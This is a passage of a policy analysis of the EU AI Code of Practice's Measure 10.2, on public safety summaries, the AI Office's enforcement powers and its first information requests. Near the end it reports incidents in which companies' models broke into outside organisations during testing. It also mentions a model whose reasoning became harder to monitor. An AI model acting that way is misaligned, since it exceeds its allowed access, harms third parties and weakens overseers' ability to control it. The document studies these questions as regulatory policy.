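Companies might respond to this kind of scrutiny by promising less. xAI later dropped its numerical limits, though outsiders can't tell whether public pressure was a reason. This risk is less serious because the Chapter requires measurable tiers in the full Framework, even if the public summary is vague. Requiring the summary to repeat those tiers would remove the incentive to make it vague.

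### Would publication help attackers?

Some details would clearly be risky to publish, such as the method testers used to get past a filter. Google has argued that less obvious details can be risky too. In the transparency index, it declined to disclose how much computing power it had used, arguing that the figure could help competitors or malicious actors reconstruct its approach if they combined it with other facts about the model.

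Security is a good reason to withhold methods and designs but a weak one for withholding results, which Measure 10.2 calls for. Companies already accept part of this distinction. Eight of the 13 companies in the index described how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, even though those two cited security when they refused to answer other questions. Wan and colleagues think that disclosing this much detail reduces security little, if at all.

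Publishing results can create some risk. If every company published how often its filters failed, an attacker could look up which model to try first. A company could reduce this risk by fixing the weakness before publishing, giving a range instead of an exact rate, or leaving the figure out and noting the omission.

Marked redactions suit this problem well. If a company states that it has removed the failure rate of its biological filters to protect them, an attacker learns almost nothing, while a researcher learns that the company measured the rate and that the AI Office should have it. A mark can sometimes reveal too much, for instance when the existence of a weakness isn't publicly known, and the company would then need to use a more general description. California already requires notices of this kind for some documents and allows for such cases.

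### Would it make companies less frank with the regulator?

The commercial objection concerns the confidential report to the AI Office as much as the public summary. Employees who expect the public to see part of the report may write with customers and courts in mind. They might describe a bad result in softer terms or decide not to run a test whose outcome could embarrass the company, and the AI Office would then receive a worse report.

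Companies seem to publish good news more readily than bad. In the transparency index, 12 of the 13 companies disclosed tests of what their models can do, but only four disclosed the results of pre-release risk tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits from customers harmed by its model. This is evidence that companies are cautious in public, but neither the index nor the German study tested whether the same companies are less candid in confidence.

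Openness can also be good for business. IBM, which scored highest in the index, advertises the trustworthiness of its models to business customers. But IBM estimates that its Granite model cost about $10 million to build, and a frontier company has far more to protect, both in money and in dangerous capabilities. IBM's example shows that publication is possible, but it doesn't show that OpenAI or Google could publish with as little risk.

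The Chapter already weakens this objection by letting a company write its public summary separately. Staff can be blunt in the Model Report because they know their exact words won't be published. The objection would be much stronger if companies had to publish the whole report with passages blacked out. A short, fixed list of public items would be safer, because employees would know from the start which facts will become public. The list could cover each risk tier, the result, the types of safeguard, the outside testers and the company's conclusion.

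Accredited reviewers offer another way to protect candour. The AI Office could approve independent experts to read the full file in confidence and publish a short opinion, much as an auditor does with a company's accounts. Reviewers who saw several companies' files could also compare results that can't be compared from the public versions. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic already promised in its 2025 policy to have outsiders review, about once a year, whether it had kept its procedural commitments.

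The reliability of accredited review would depend on who chose and paid the reviewers, since an expert who relies on one company for work has a reason to be lenient. Readers would also have to accept the reviewers' opinion without seeing the evidence. Accredited review is therefore most useful for material that really is too dangerous to publish, and is a poor substitute for publishing the rest.

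### A public list of judgement calls

Martino Lena (November 2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that outside experts still judge a company by standards the company has set, a problem that more reviewers wouldn't solve. Many of those standards, she argues, are value judgements that read like technical methods. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public taxonomy of the steps in a model's life at which developers have to make such judgements.

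One of Martino Lena's examples is the Astra system card, in which OpenAI uses scores that count refusals as correct. This risks attributing a dangerous ability to a model that lacks it, while counting refusals as wrong risks missing one that it has. She considers OpenAI's choice defensible but objects that OpenAI doesn't distinguish it from a technical choice in the card and isn't required to.

Another of her examples is OpenAI's decision to release Astra although the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Better science could measure the decline in monitorability more precisely, but it couldn't settle how much decline is acceptable. She also mentions that Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute no access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and days later committed to hosting outside evaluators. She thinks Anthropic had discretion over both decisions.

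She proposes that the next revision of the Code require companies to place their decisions within the taxonomy and give the principles behind them. The taxonomy could follow the Code's existing stages, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release, but it would not tell companies how to decide. The AI Office could then see where most companies agree and ask those that are consistently unusual to explain why. It could draft a first version of the taxonomy from public documents without waiting for the companies.

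Readers of current summaries can't tell whether a company considered a question or never asked it. The proposal would fix this, one of the summaries' main weaknesses, with a standard list that would show which questions a company left unanswered. The list would also reveal few secrets, since a rule for counting refusals doesn't help anyone get past a filter.

Outsiders would gain much less if companies gave their answers only in the confidential Model Report. The taxonomy would be public, but its questions are of limited use without the answers. The public summary would need to show, beside each published result, at least the choices that determined it. Companies might also answer with stock phrases about balancing safety and usefulness. That would be harder if each entry had to name the alternative the company rejected and, where possible, give the result under it. OpenAI's biology scores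 already come close to this, because a reader who disagrees with its treatment of refusals can find the score under the alternative in the other column.

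## What can the AI Office do about a missing or thin summary?

The AI Office can ask a signatory why it has published no summary, or only a very short one, and the signatory risks a fine if its answer is misleading. A fine for the missing summary itself is much less likely, because the AI Act does not expressly require signatories to publish one. No public account of the Office's first enforcement steps mentions Measure 10.2.

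### The powers in force since August 2026

The Office prefers to start by talking to the company. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says the formal powers are for cases where dialogues aren't sufficient. A dialogue could fix a thin summary, since the company could add its test results and safeguards within days, though outsiders might never learn that the Office had asked.

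The first formal power is in Article 91, which lets the Commission demand the documents a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, or any other information it needs to check compliance. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. The Office should already have the full Model Report, so it would mainly ask why the provider has not published a summary. The provider would then have to say whether it relied on the exemption for similarly safe models or judged publication unnecessary.

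Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model itself, either because the provider's information was insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. This access can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. The provider may also have to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity. An evaluation can't establish whether a summary was due, but it could expose a false one. If a provider had written that its filters stop 95% of attacks and the evaluators got through half the time, the Office would have much more to pursue than a failure to publish.

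Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its obligations, to mitigate a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The compliance power is of limited use here because the Act ties it to Articles 53 and 54, which don't contain the systemic-risk duties. The mitigation power covers those risks, but only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Chapter's glossary treats publication as a kind of mitigation, so the Office could in theory request a summary this way, though by then it would probably want something stronger.

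A negotiated commitment is more practical. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that a provider can offer commitments during a structured dialogue about a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding. He compares this to EU competition law, where companies offer remedies to end a case without a finding of infringement. For example, a provider could offer to publish a summary with every major release. If it broke a binding commitment, the Commission could reopen proceedings it had closed.

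Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the relevant provisions of the Act, fails to answer a request for information or answers it misleadingly, ignores a measure requested under Article 93, or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies above a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and one with €100 million up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for failures to provide information or access, but ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the same maximum for every ground.

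Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It can act sooner, and even keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie infringement of the Act. A missing summary would hardly ever meet either condition.

### Is a breach of Measure 10.2 a breach of the Act?

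Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers for infringing the AI Act, but the Code isn't part of the Act. The Commission therefore can't fine a company merely for breaking Measure 10.2. It would have to show that by not publishing a summary, the company also broke Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

The Measure's opening condition offers a way to do this, since a company that withholds a summary needed to assess or mitigate a risk has fallen short on one of those two duties. The argument is convincing in the earlier example of DNA manufacturers who can't tighten their screening without a warning, because a company that withheld the warning would have failed to mitigate the risk.

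It is less convincing on the broad reading, under which publication is normally necessary because outside scrutiny improves the assessment. Article 55 makes the provider responsible for assessing risk. The provider could answer that it did so, that the AI Office has the evidence, and that the Act gives outsiders no right to check the assessment. The broad reading therefore requires the most summaries but gives the Commission the weakest case for a fine when one is missing. A thin summary is even harder to punish, because the Commission would have to show that the specific details omitted were necessary.

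A signatory could instead lose some of the benefit of having signed. According to the Commission's guidelines, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, enforcement for companies that adhere to an adequate code will focus on whether they keep to it, and these companies will enjoy "increased trust". A signatory that ignores Measure 10.2 gives the Office a reason to trust it less.

Commentators disagree about how much legal protection a company could lose. Martino Lena writes that companies sign the Code to create a presumption of compliance with Articles 53 and 55. The Future of Life Institute says that codes provide no such presumption. The institute's view fits better with the Commission's description of the Code as a voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. If the institute is right, the loss is practical, in that the company could expect more questions and have to supply more proof,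 and it might get less credit for the Code if the Commission fined it for something else.

The Commission's treatment of xAI is the closest thing to a ruling on partial adherence. xAI didn't sign two of the Code's chapters, and the Commission expects it to demonstrate compliance on their subjects by "alternative adequate means". But xAI declined those chapters openly, which is different from signing a chapter and then skipping a measure in it. If the Commission applied the same approach to a company that signed but skipped Measure 10.2, the company would have to show by other means whatever the measure was meant to show. It might point to its full Model Report, since the Act doesn't expressly require anything to be public.

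In a 2025 statement carried by EUbusiness, the Commission said that the AI Office would work closely with providers in the first year, particularly those adhering to the Code, to help them comply. That year ended on 2 August 2026, so a signatory can't rely on the statement to excuse a summary that is missing now.

A company would also have kept to the Code if it had considered the question and reached a defensible view that publication was unnecessary. The Code's vague wording makes this the obvious defence. On balance, omitting a summary would usually reduce the Commission's trust in a signatory, and would break Article 55 only if the omission left a risk unassessed or unmitigated.

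### Who could bring a case to the Office

A researcher who notices a missing summary has no formal way to complain to the AI Office. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) reports that the Office's public complaints tool excludes the obligations of model providers under Articles 53 to 55. The Future of Life Institute has suggested that a person might instead complain to a national authority under Article 85, and the authority could ask the Commission to use its powers. The institute acknowledges that this interpretation is unconfirmed, and the Commission's own tool reflects a narrower reading.

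Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission under Article 89(2), but they must allege an infringement of the Act, so they would face the same legal difficulty as the Commission. The Office's whistleblower tool may be more useful. Engineers, contractors and compliance staff can use it anonymously, and they are the most likely to know that a published summary left out a bad result.

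The scientific panel can also issue a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level and a simple majority of its members agree. A missing or thin summary wouldn't normally be such a risk. After an alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93.

### The first requests for information

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* supports this. It reported on Wednesday 26 August that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had said the requests went out that week. Mondaq's date of Saturday 29 August must therefore be too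 late, and may be the date of a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen wrote that weekend. According to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), the Commission made a public statement on 1 September, which confirmed only that the requests had gone out.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission's safety questions covered how companies protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that the Commission also sent guidance on how to conduct an external evaluation.

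None of these accounts mentions summaries of Frameworks or Model Reports. The Commission did ask about publication in the other set of requests, which concerned copyright. These went to developers that hadn't published the summary of their training content or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. The Office therefore pursued companies over a missing public document, first informally and then with a formal request. But it didn't first have to prove that publication was necessary, because the Act expressly requires the training-content summary.

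Reports conflict on how many companies received requests. Euractiv and Mondaq report that more than 30 received the copyright requests alone. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier gave the same figure for the safety and copyright requests combined, as reported in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies received safety requests and about 20 received copyright requests, which fits Regnier's account.

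Regnier refused to name the recipients, saying that these were simple requests and that the dialogue with all the companies was continuing. On 9 October, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Virkkunen had confirmed the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. She had told Euractiv that not every provider received questions, because the Commission was already in close contact with some. The fact that a company received no questions therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the Office was satisfied with it.

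The documents were titled "Simple request for information", but Euractiv explains that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine the company for not responding.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report of 14 October, says that the Office sent requests to the two companies after finding that the documents they had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient. The requests concerned incidents that summer in which the companies' models broke into outside organisations during testing. This suggests that the Office won't settle for whatever a company chooses to disclose, though the report doesn't say whether the documents were public. Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents at all.

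Reports up to early December 2026 mention no evaluation, formal proceedings or fine over a safety summary. The Office has more urgent work and few people to do it. According to the headline of Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, published before enforcement began, 40 people were working on AI safety. Those staff would have struggled to justify starting with thin summaries while models were attacking real companies.

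### Softer tools

The Office could settle much of the uncertainty without opening a case. It chairs the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that works towards consistent application of the Code. The Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered how evidence of real-world use should feed into a company's risk assessment, and clauses that let a company accept more risk because competitors have released comparably dangerous models. The Office said companies could rely on such a clause only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. The reported topics also included web crawlers, but not Measure 10.2.

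The Office could put the meaning of "necessary" on the agenda in the same way. It might say, for example, that a summary is normally due when a model reaches a new systemic risk tier, and that a company that doesn't publish one should explain why. Signatories would find such guidance hard to ignore, but it wouldn't solve the problem with fines, because the Office can explain Article 55 but can't add a duty to it.

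The Commission has also begun to publish detailed interpretations of the Code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, issued on 28 October 2026, covers Commitment 8, on who in a company is responsible for risk. It interprets the text by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and takes account of proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have practical effect. It ends with recommendations, including a checklist for companies.

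Its abstract doesn't mention Measure 10.2, but the same method would suit it well. The ordinary meaning of "necessary" favours companies that want to publish little. *Effet utile* favours more publication, since a promise that almost never applied would have little effect. Proportionality would help decide how long a summary should be, because a company can report a result without the details that make it dangerous or commercially valuable. A checklist of what a summary should contain would probably help readers more than a long argument about when one is due.

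A revision of the Code could go further by restoring the publication deadlines of the December 2024 draft, or by requiring a company to explain why it has published nothing. Martino Lena, who wants her taxonomy included in the next revision, objects that under the present text a provider can meet the requirements "while disclosing little". No revision of Measure 10.2 had been reported by early December 2026. A stricter version would bind only the companies that accepted it, and providers objected to a general duty to publish when the Code was first drafted. The Commission would have to weigh better summaries against the risk that a large developer would leave the Code.

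### Where Meta stands

Meta made no promise under Measure 10.2, so the AI Office can't accuse it of breaking one. But the Office can use all the same powers against Meta that it has against signatories, and could invoke Article 55 if the company didn't disclose a danger that others needed to know about in order to reduce.

According to Christoph, under the Commission's guidelines, companies that refuse to sign the Code should expect to receive more requests for information and to provide more detail in response. The Office may therefore learn more about Meta's models through formal requests than it would if Meta were a trusted signatory, but the answers would be confidential, so the public would not benefit from them.

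If a signatory breaks only Measure 10.2 and otherwise meets Article 55, the most the Office can readily do is treat it as it already treats Meta, with closer scrutiny and less trust. That may persuade a company that values its good standing in Brussels to publish, but it may not persuade one that regards the extra questions as routine.
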